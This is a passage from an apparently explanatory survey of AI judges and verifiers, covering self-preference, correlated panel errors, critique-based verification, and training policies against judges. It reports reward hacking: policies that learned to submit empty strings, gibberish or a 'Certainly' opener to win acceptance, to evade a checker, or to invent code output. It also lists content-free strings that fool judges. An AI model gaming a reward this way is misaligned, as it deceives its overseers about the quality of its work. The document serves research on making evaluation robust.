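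Jin and colleagues use a statistical model to express each judge's extra leniency towards its own errors as an odds ratio, the factor by which the judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer rise if it wrote that answer. The table's last column converts each ratio into a percentage for a hypothetical case in which the judge accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models.

| Judge | Odds ratio for its own errors | Own errors accepted, if it accepts 60% of others' |
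|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 78% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 83% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 87% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 89% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 93% |

All six ratios were well above 1, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for any of them.

A judge might simply favor its own style, whether the answer is right or wrong. One test of this used 1,200 answers, half of them correct. On average, judges accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct ones. The difference of 7.1 points suggests that a general preference doesn't fully explain the result, but it varied widely between models, from 26 points for Gemma to −7 for Phi-4.

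The 10.5 points may not reflect a preference for familiar style either. A judge that solves the question again and compares answers will tend to agree with its own earlier answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers took 1,503 wrong answers and had the model that wrote each one answer the question again without seeing its first answer, so the first answer could not have persuaded it. The second answer was correct 8% of the time and repeated the error, or was compatible with it, 76% of the time. When the researchers used these second answers to judge the original ones, the average false acceptance rate rose on all five datasets, for example from 68% to 95% on SLAKE.

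Repeated feedback from the same model didn't remove its errors. Over five rounds in which each model judged and then revised its own answers, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

These results come from fairly small models and one domain. In a smaller comparison, false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones. Misreading a scan may also be a more repeatable mistake than a calculation slip, so the odds ratios may differ for maths or code.

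### How many votes a panel is worth

Developers often combine several judges, hoping that their mistakes will cancel out. This works only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

Let a judge's error be 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. Suppose that every judge's error has variance v and that any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The sum of k judges' errors then has variance kv + k(k − 1)ρv, and their average has variance

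v(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

The average of m independent judges has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, m is 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. As the panel grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so a panel of any size with this correlation would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges.

These figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main test used 1,000 items from MNLI, a dataset where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli repeated the test on a similar dataset (SNLI), on one about choosing the more plausible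 explanation (AlphaNLI), and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers. Kohli also used a simulation to estimate how accurate the panel's majority vote would have been if the judges' errors had been independent.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
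| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Some MNLI items are ambiguous, so the majority label may not be the only defensible one. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. Choosing models from different companies also helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

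A panel of judges can still help when their errors overlap. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations for e-commerce data provided only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Adding a new model family helped more than adding another prompt for the same family, because errors were less correlated between families (0.34) than within them (0.53).

#### Newer judges

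Correlations are at least as high among more recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.41 independent ones.

Wrong labels could account for part of that correlation, since when a label is wrong, accurate judges all appear to be wrong together. If 4% of labels were wrong and the judges otherwise erred independently, three judges with a measured error rate of 8% would show a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation for a panel of weaker open models, but those models make so many mistakes that a few bad labels matter much less.

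More effective votes mean that a panel contains more independent evidence, but they don't guarantee that it is right more often. A panel of ten prompted judges, using five small open models, had 3.75 effective votes on the same pairs, but its majority verdict was correct only 60.3% of the time, counting ties as wrong. The three frontier judges reached 93.3%. Adding five open judges to a panel of six frontier ones raised the effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83, but accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

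Judges can also repeat each other's most confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 84 cases in which a cheaper grading model was confidently wrong. Language-model judges repeated its answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were unrelated. A second opinion from these judges would have corrected at most 4% of the verdicts.

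### Whether better aggregation helps

Majority voting gives every judge equal weight, so a better way of combining votes might recover some of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy, and also tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of agreement, without labels. The best result came from Dawid–Skene on AlphaNLI, which raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% and closed about 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated independent judges. On MNLI, the same method lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%.

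Weights that accounted for the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI. Hossain and colleagues similarly found that a filter discounting agreement between correlated judges did no better than a simple majority vote on any of eight factuality datasets.

#### CARE

A more favourable result comes from Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*. Their method assumes that a judge's score reflects the true quality of an answer and also hidden influences, such as length, that affect many judges at once. In the version for numerical scores, CARE works in three steps:

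1. It estimates how the judges' scores vary together.
2. It separates direct links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many of them.
3. It treats the strongest shared factor as quality and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow it.

None of these steps needs correct answers. The researchers tested CARE on 12 benchmarks with 11 to 20 judges, all small models with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest improvement was a 26.8% reduction in scoring error on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, but that was relative to majority voting, which is a poor way to combine numerical scores. Relative to averaging the scores, the reduction was 9%. Across all six scoring benchmarks, CARE reduced the error by an average of 17% relative to averaging.

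One of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five of the six classification and preference benchmarks. But the better version varied by benchmark, and the worse one could be less accurate than a majority vote. On one preference benchmark, the two versions scored 69.5% and 54.3%, while a majority vote scored 62.6%.

CARE also reduced the acceptance of empty answers. When the whole answer was "Thought process:", the majority of judges accepted it 67.4% of the time, even though they were given the correct answer, and CARE reduced that rate to zero. When the answer was only the word "Solution", CARE lowered the rate from 55.8% to 37.1%. Every answer in this test was wrong, so it didn't measure how often CARE rejects correct answers.

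Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as other ways of combining correlated votes, but did not test CARE. Both sets of results can be right, because CARE can correct for some shared biases and not others. It can correct for length if some judges are more sensitive to it than others, because their scores then contain evidence of the bias. If every judge makes the same factual error, they will all score the wrong answer highly, and their scores will look like agreement about quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the strongest factor shared by the judges' scores may not be quality.

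### Repeated checks and the answers that always pass

A similar limit applies when one judge checks an answer several times and the answer is returned only if it passes every check. In Han's theory, each wrong answer has its own probability a of passing a check. Its chance of passing k checks is a^k, so the share of wrong answers that survive is the average of a^k over all wrong answers. Raising the average acceptance rate to the power k underestimates this share, unless every wrong answer has the same a.

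Suppose a generator writes 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and the judge always accepts the correct ones. Of the wrong answers, 80 contain ordinary mistakes and have a 20% chance of passing each check. The other 20 contain a mistake that the judge shares, and they always pass. On average, a single check accepts 36% of the wrong answers.

| Checks | Wrong answers left | Share of accepted answers that are correct | Share predicted from 36% and independent checks |
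|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 23.2 | 81.2% | 88.5% |
| 3 | 20.6 | 82.9% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 20.0 | 83.3% | 99.4% |

The second check removes about 13 wrong answers, the third removes fewer than three, and after that almost nothing changes. If b is the share of wrong answers that always pass and p is the generator's accuracy, the share of accepted answers that are correct can never exceed

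p / (p + (1 − p)b),

which is 83.3% here. Only a check that rejects some of those 20 answers can raise the ceiling, such as one by a judge from another family with different blind spots.

More checks can lower the share of accepted answers that are correct if the judge sometimes rejects correct answers. In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are initially correct, and a single check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. In this example, fewer correct answers than wrong ones pass nearly every time, so a long series of checks eventually removes correct answers faster.

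A developer can estimate the correlation between checks from two verdicts on each of a large set of known wrong answers. Finding the ceiling takes many more verdicts per answer, because a wrong answer that passes 97% of the time will pass five checks in a row 86% of the time, so it looks almost the same as one that always passes. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per answer could not reliably distinguish a ceiling of 91% from no ceiling, but 50 could. The size of b for current models is unknown.

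## Judges that write out their reasoning

An answer that passes the same check every time may still fail a more careful one. The usual way to make a judge more careful is to have it write a critique before its verdict, so it can redo a calculation or reread the question.

### From critique to score

Zhang and colleagues set out the basic procedure in 2024:

1. The judge receives the question and one solution, with an instruction to verify the solution step by step.
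2. It writes a critique, usually taking the steps in order and marking each as correct or incorrect.
3. The text then asks whether the answer is correct. The model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the probability of "Yes" is the score for this critique.
4. The judge repeats steps 2 and 3 with some randomness, so that each critique is different, and averages the results.

For a question x, a solution y and critiques v₁ to v_K, the score is

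score(x, y) = (1/K) · Σ P("Yes" | x, y, vᵢ),

where K was 32 in most of the experiments.

In one problem, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the solver must find the percentage of her time spent editing. One solution had the correct total of 7.5 hours but divided 90 by 7.5 and answered 12%. A scalar reward model scored this solution at 0.84. The generative verifier wrote in its critique that the 90 minutes should be converted to 1.5 hours, which gives 20%, and scored the solution at 0.25.

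The difference was smaller on a harder algebra problem, where a solution simplified −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2 instead of 3x/2 − 13. The scalar model gave it 0.83 and the generative verifier gave it 0.44, so many of the 32 critiques probably missed the error. Using more critiques would make the 0.44 more precise but would not move it towards zero.

### Training a judge to write critiques

Zhang and colleagues used models that are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest. But their training method addressed the problem of where to get good critiques to learn from, and that problem still exists.

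The researchers showed Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro a correct solution while it wrote each critique, then discarded critiques with the wrong verdict. Checking the verdict alone would not have been enough, because a model that guesses is right half the time and its reasoning may be worthless. They then trained smaller Gemma models to produce the remaining critiques without seeing the correct solution. Adding some correct solutions to the training data, so that the judge also learned to solve problems, improved its verdicts on every task.

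Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of GSM8K problems in a single attempt. Using a 9-billion-parameter generative verifier to choose among several attempts raised that to 93.4%. The verifier was trained only on school maths, but it also raised accuracy on the competition problems in MATH from 28% to 44.6%.

Much of that gain came simply from using a trained judge. The table compares the verifier with a scalar reward model on maths questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions.

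| Subject | No selection | Scalar reward model | Generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school maths | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College maths | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Written reasoning added 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points, with larger gains on harder subjects. A version that answered "Yes" or "No" without a critique did about as well as the scalar model or slightly better, so most of the improvement came from the critique rather than the change in output format.

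Critiques take a lot of compute, since scoring 32 solutions with 32 critiques each requires 1,024 critiques per question. On college maths, though, a single critique per solution was enough to beat the scalar model. On MATH, the judge that writes critiques matched the scalar model's best-of-32 accuracy with about five solutions.

### What reasoning improves in later judges

Researchers can switch reasoning on or off in many newer models, which allows a cleaner comparison because the judge is otherwise the same. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, showing them each pair of answers in both orders.

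With reasoning on, the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over the four categories rose from 79.1% to 89.7%. Almost none of the gain came from ordinary chat, where accuracy was already 95%. It rose from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat comparisons and from 77.1% to 96.1% on maths and programming. Reasoning used about 1.8 times as much computation. The alternatives were less effective:

| Addition to the 4B judge | Gain in accuracy | Computation, relative to the plain judge |
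|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +10.5 points | 1.8 times |
| A reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +6.2 points | 1.4 times |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | +4.5 points | 8.2 times |
| Combining several verdicts, without reasoning | +0.9 points | 3 times |

There were two exceptions. On safety questions, a detailed marking rubric gave 95.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for reasoning. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did worse than random guessing on difficult chat and on safety, scoring below 50% even when it reasoned.

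#### Bias by bias

Jayarao and colleagues also changed something irrelevant about 1,000 of the comparisons and measured how consistent the 4B judge's verdicts were.

| Change | Consistency without reasoning | Consistency with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| A claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| Naming the source, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
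| Giving the source a demographic identity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| A sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Making the worse answer longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Every row improves with reasoning, but this may be because reasoning makes near-arbitrary verdicts rarer, which alone would raise every figure in the table. Without reasoning, the sentence about the animal shelter changed 11% of verdicts, although it is hard to see why it should favour either answer. Many of the judge's verdicts must have been so close to arbitrary that almost any change to the prompt could change them.

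The length test covered only two of the four categories. In those two, the shelter sentence changed 15.7% of verdicts without reasoning and 7.2% with it, while lengthening the worse answer changed 26.1% and 16.5%. Length thus added roughly 10.4 percentage points without reasoning and 9.4 with it, though the two tests did not use exactly the same questions. This suggests that reasoning made the judge's verdicts more stable overall but barely reduced its bias toward long answers. That would fit Soumik's finding that step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o favour padded answers more.

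Consistency and accuracy both improved in this experiment, but a judge can be consistent without being accurate if it gives the same wrong verdict after every change.

#### Findings lost in the verdict

A judge's critique can identify a problem that its final score doesn't reflect. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts by an AI agent to speed up a slow database query. In one, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and checked that the new query gave the same output. In the other, it built a new database and never compared the results on the real one. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning mentioned this difference, but in such mild terms that a whole-number score could easily have failed to reflect it.

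Kwok and colleagues average all of a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the most likely one. Suppose a judge's most likely score for each of two solutions is 15 out of 20, with a probability of 60%. If the remaining 40% is on 14 for the first solution and on 16 for the second, their average scores are 14.6 and 15.4. A judge that used only the most likely score would report a tie. Such ties happened in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

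This change raised the share of pairs in which the successful attempt outscored the failed one from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%, and combining three separate marking criteria gave 78.3%, against 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of them. The judge analysed the attempts before scoring them in all these tests, so the tests do not measure the benefit of reasoning itself. Repeating the evaluation added little. Even with 16 evaluations, the judge got more than a fifth of the pairs wrong, and most of those errors are presumably systematic.

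### Following the solution or solving the problem again

A judge writing a critique can check whether each step of the solution is right given the earlier steps, or it can solve the problem itself and compare the results. Many critiques include some of both.

Following the solution is easier, because the judge doesn't have to find a method. Zhang and colleagues' verifier often worked this way, writing out the result it expected at a given step and comparing it with the solution's. This works well for finding slips, such as the 90 minutes that should have been 1.5 hours. It works badly when the solution sets up the problem wrongly, because every later step can then be correct. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the claim that two primes with an even sum must both be odd, and repeated it in its own critique. A longer critique that kept this assumption would still have found nothing wrong.

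A judge that solves the problem again can expose a bad premise, but its own answer may be wrong. It may then reject a correct solution, as GPT-4o did in the puzzle with the coloured balls, or accept a wrong solution that contains the same mistake.

BFF-Bench contains 160 finance questions with answers written by professionals. Experts marked 1,200 model responses to these questions and to some difficult general ones. Without a correct reference answer, judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions that the judges could answer correctly themselves. Giving the judges references written by experts largely solved this problem. A judge that can't answer a question can still write a fluent critique of someone else's answer, and the critique may not reveal that the judge doesn't know the answer.

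Combining the two methods can help if they are independent. Suppose a judge misses the error in 40% of wrong solutions when it follows the steps, and its own answer matches the wrong one 15% of the time. If the two checks are independent and a solution must pass both, the judge accepts 0.4 × 0.15 = 6% of wrong solutions. But if the judge reads the solution first and, whenever it misses the error, repeats the solution's reasoning 80% of the time, it accepts at least 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, which is little better than the 40% it would accept with the first check alone. GPT-4's miscount of the 20 integers was a failure of this kind, since its prompt told it to solve the problem first.

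### Simple patterns that fool reasoning judges

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that very crude text could make judges report that an answer matched a known correct one. This comparison should be much easier than either kind of checking.

The researchers tested 16 judges on 471 maths problems for which the judges had the correct answer. Instead of real attempts, they submitted 13 kinds of text, including a single bracket, a thousand random characters, the word "Correct" and fake instructions to the judge. The pattern they called an answer explanation claimed that the answer was right and gave an empty reason, such as that step-by-step checking had confirmed it. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted such text.

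| Judge | Writes reasoning | Trained to compare answers | Average over 13 patterns | Worst pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Yes | No | 23.7% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Yes | No | 12.0% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | No | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | No | 12.3% | 25.5% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Yes | Yes | 18.8% | 35.0% |
| General-Verifier | Yes | Yes | 7.7% | 28.5% |
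| xVerify-0.5B | No | Yes | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| xVerify-3B | No | Yes | 0.4% | 1.1% |

The 77.9% figure is an extreme case, from one small maths model tested on the answer-explanation pattern. Larger general-purpose models did far better, but models specialised in maths were weak even at 72 billion parameters. The two xVerify models, which give a verdict without reasoning, hardly ever accepted any of the patterns.

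Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for xVerify's robustness. Misleading text has more chances to steer a judge that writes freely before its verdict, and training on verdicts alone may teach a judge to ignore superficial features. One of their transcripts supports the first explanation. The problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, the correct answer was 0.3, and the submitted answer was only an opening curly bracket. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B wrote that the submission was a set containing the number 0.3 and that a set with one element is equivalent to that element. It then concluded that the answers matched.

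#### The training runs

The curly bracket came from a training run with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy. A rule-based program graded the policy's answers first. A model judge then rechecked the answers the program had rejected, since some were correct but in an unusual format.

The policy's best average score on six maths benchmarks was 57.3% with the untrained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the model judge, and 55.0% when the program was the only judge. Huang and colleagues then trained this model judge on about 20,000 of its own critiques whose verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's. The trained judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, did better on a fixed test of answers that the program had rejected. It accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

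This judge was worse to train on, and the policy's best score was 55.6%. After about 450 training steps, the policy's reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's ratings of the same answers fell. The policy had started submitting single symbols and long strings of gibberish. The same judge also failed in runs on a second maths dataset and on science questions.

In a run with xVerify-3B, which doesn't write out reasoning, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment at every reported step, up to step 550. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend using judges that don't write reasoning in training. But the runs with General-Verifier and the untrained 1.5B model, which both write reasoning, apparently didn't collapse either. The untrained model accepted single symbols 23.6% of the time in the pattern test, not much less than the 29.5% of its trained version. The researchers suspect that the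 policy wasn't strong enough to discover that weakness.

### Content-free answers and judges that only say yes or no

In that table, all the judges that skip the reasoning had also trained for the task, so it can't show whether skipping the reasoning or being trained protected them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the missing comparison in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave 12 judges a question, the correct answer and one of ten strings with no content, such as a blank space, a colon, "Solution" or "Thought process:". The general-purpose judges had to reply with only YES or NO. The questions came from five datasets, three of them in maths.

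| Judge | Average acceptance | Worst string and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Leaving out the reasoning offers no protection by itself. Qwen2.5-72B accepted two-thirds of these strings when it gave only a verdict. In Huang and colleagues' test, where it wrote out its reasoning, it accepted an average of 1.2% of the patterns. Differences between the prompts may explain much of that gap. Huang and colleagues describe a prompt for untrained judges that leaves out the question and includes an instruction to reject nonsensical strings.

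The weaknesses also depend on the exact string. On problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time. A test with only a few strings could easily miss the one a judge accepts most often.

GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues used to evaluate the policy, also accepted a lone colon as a correct answer on 24% of GSM8K problems. It may therefore have overrated the policy's empty answers, and the real decline in that training run could have been steeper than it appeared.

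Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem through the collapsed training run mentioned earlier, in which their policy ended up writing little except "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted about 90% of the collapsed policy's outputs.

#### Adding reasoning

The researchers then had four of the judges reason step by step and took a majority vote over five verdicts. Each cell shows the average acceptance of the ten strings before and after this change.

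| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 12.8% → 87.6% | 87.6% → 95.5% | 79.1% → 77.9% | 83.4% → 96.7% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 22.1% → 51.6% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 87.7% → 82.8% |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 3.9% → 4.2% | 54.0% → 38.1% | 82.0% → 7.9% | 89.1% → 57.4% |
| Multi-subject RLVR (many subjects) | 9.0% → 34.6% | 51.4% → 5.3% | 55.0% → 30.8% | 66.2% → 43.4% |
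| NaturalReasoning (open questions) | 15.2% → 23.9% | 62.3% → 34.5% | 83.0% → 48.4% | 76.6% → 66.8% |
| Average | 12.6% → 40.4% | 66.8% → 50.9% | 76.9% → 41.5% | 80.6% → 69.4% |

Writing out their reasoning helped three of the four judges on average, though all four remained vulnerable. It made the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, more than three times as likely to accept an empty answer.

In the maths rows, when the judges write out their reasoning, all four accept empty answers most often on the easiest problems and least often on the hardest. This is strange if they are comparing the submission with the correct answer, because an empty string is just as easy to reject on an easy problem as on a hard one.

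Zhao and colleagues proposed a hypothesis for the high rates among larger models that would also explain this. They suggest that the judge solves the problem itself, compares its own result, rather than the submission, with the reference answer, and accepts the submission because the two match. The judge usually solves GSM8K problems correctly, so its result usually matches the reference, whereas it usually fails on AIME problems and gets no match. The ability to solve the problem, which normally helps a judge, would then cause the error.

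A further test supports this idea. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, leaving the judge nothing to solve, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate without reasoning fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. But on NaturalReasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must also be involved. Claude Sonnet 4 also fits the pattern poorly. The researchers had noticed this model solving problems for itself, yet it accepted more empty answers on AIME (28.2%) than on GSM8K (4.7%).

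#### A hardened judge

To fix this, the researchers trained a judge on examples of the problem. They started with the 160,000 marked answers used to train Multi-sub RM, a judge from *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that gives only a verdict. They added 20,000 answers containing only the first sentence of a solution, typically a statement that solving the problem requires finding some quantity. They labelled all 20,000 as wrong and left the ten test strings out of the training data.

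The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted the test strings 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. A 32-billion-parameter version averaged 0.8%, with a worst case of 5.4%. Master-RM-7B still did ordinary judging about as well as Multi-sub RM. On *VerifyBench*, which contains real responses, it was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% for Multi-sub RM. On a harder version of that benchmark, it was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 82.5%.

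Ordinary training on marked answers produced most of the improvement. It cut the average from 12.6% in Qwen2.5-7B, the base model for both judges, to 1.1% in Multi-sub RM. The extra 20,000 examples reduced it to 0.1%. Ordinary training is also the most likely explanation for xVerify's robustness. The most robust judges were all trained on many answers to give verdicts without reasoning, while untrained judges that give such verdicts can be as vulnerable as any. It is less clear whether equally thorough training would protect a judge that writes out its reasoning, because the two trained reasoning judges in Huang and colleagues' test also differ from xVerify in their data and base models.

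#### What empty answers reveal about persuasion

These experiments show that a judge can output "correct" without successfully comparing the response with the right answer, even when that answer is in the prompt. They reveal little about persuasion, because a colon contains no argument, plausible step or subtle mistake. The answer-explanation pattern comes closest to persuasion, but it only asserts that the answer is right.

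A judge could also do well on responses without content and badly on complete but wrong solutions, or the reverse. Master-RM learned to reject openings without content, which doesn't help it catch a complete solution that misreads the question. A judge that sometimes accepts a blank space might still be good at finding mistakes in full solutions, because they give it something to check. Every test in this group supplied the correct answer, so none measures the harder task of judging without one.

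### Which errors reasoning removes, leaves and adds

Most of the evidence shows that writing out their reasoning generally helps judges evaluate real answers, and the benefit is large on difficult comparisons. The effect varies widely by type of error.

| Error | Effect of written reasoning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slips within a step, such as mixed units | Removes many | Critiques caught slips that a scalar model scored above 0.8 |
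| Verdicts that change with the order of the answers | Removes about half | Inconsistent verdicts fell from 16.6% to 8.7% in a 4B judge |
| Preference for longer answers | Leaves most of it | The effect specific to length fell only from about 10 points to 9, and GPT-4o's preference for padding grew |
| Coherent mistakes by strong generators | Removes some | Qwen3 judges in thinking mode still caught fewer errors from stronger generators |
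| Gaps in the judge's knowledge | Leaves them | Judges without a reference agreed with finance experts mainly on questions they could answer |
| Acceptance of empty answers | Depends on the judge | The average fell for three judges and rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for a fourth |
| Rejection of a correct answer because of the judge's own faulty solution | Adds some | GPT-4o rejected the right answer to the puzzle with the coloured balls |
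| Invented grounds for accepting an answer | Adds some | A judge read a lone bracket as a set containing the correct answer |

The critique lets readers see the errors in the last two rows, such as the bracket turning into a set, which a "YES" alone would not reveal. Written reasoning is therefore useful for diagnosing a judge, although a judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, which becomes a serious problem with proofs.

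## What a generator learns when it is trained against a judge

Best-of-N selection can return only answers that the generator already produces. If one answer in a hundred contains a trick that gets the judge's top score, about 8% of eight-answer pools will contain the trick, and that rate doesn't rise as the system answers more questions. But if a developer trains the generator using the judge's verdicts as rewards, the trick can become more common.

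### How a rare false acceptance becomes a habit

Group Relative Policy Optimization compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group, so a trick spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, express this as an average advantage. If the judge accepts the trick with probability a and the policy's answers overall with probability q, an answer containing the trick has an average advantage of

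(a − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

Suppose a is 0.6. On hard problems with q = 0.2, the average advantage is +1, so training reinforces the trick. On easy problems with q = 0.8, the average advantage is −0.5, so training suppresses the trick, even though the judge has the same weakness in both cases.

If each training step raises the odds of the trick by 5%, its share of the answers grows from 1% to 57% in 100 steps and to over 99% in 200. If the judge always accepts the trick, a group in which every answer uses it gets identical rewards, so all the advantages are zero and training can no longer correct the mistake.

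*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also contrasts best-of-N sampling with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on scores from a reward model trained to imitate human ratings. Stronger training pressure moves the policy further from the original model and towards highly rewarded answers, whereas best-of-N keeps sampling from the original model.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

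Most random errors do much less damage. If a judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, a correct answer earns an average reward of T and a wrong one earns F. Subtracting the group mean removes what the two rewards have in common and leaves a learning signal proportional to T − F (Youden's index). With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, the signal is roughly 80% as strong as a perfect judge's. No phrase or format can raise a wrong answer's chance of being accepted, so the policy can earn more only by being right more often. In theory, the policy improves when the index is positive, learns nothing at zero, and gets worse below zero.

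Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%, which the theory doesn't predict. In other experiments with a fixed training budget, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, though the training settings may explain part of that. False acceptances also seem to do more harm than false rejections. With the index at 0.3 in both cases, a policy reached 14.6% on programming problems when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0% when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8% when there were no errors.

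*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors by adding both to an otherwise perfect checking program. Two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, learned to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90% over 500 steps. Moderate random errors mainly delayed this improvement.

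Systematic false rejections also delayed learning, because the policies first learned to avoid them. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words in a way that confused the checker's language detector. Both models then learned arithmetic.

Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage to accuracy. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and 0.6% with the "python" checker, compared with 85.6% with the perfect checker. The policy trained with the "Certainly" checker opened with that word and then usually did the sum properly, while the one trained with the "python" checker wrote code that it couldn't run and invented the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054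 instead of the correct answer, 79.637.

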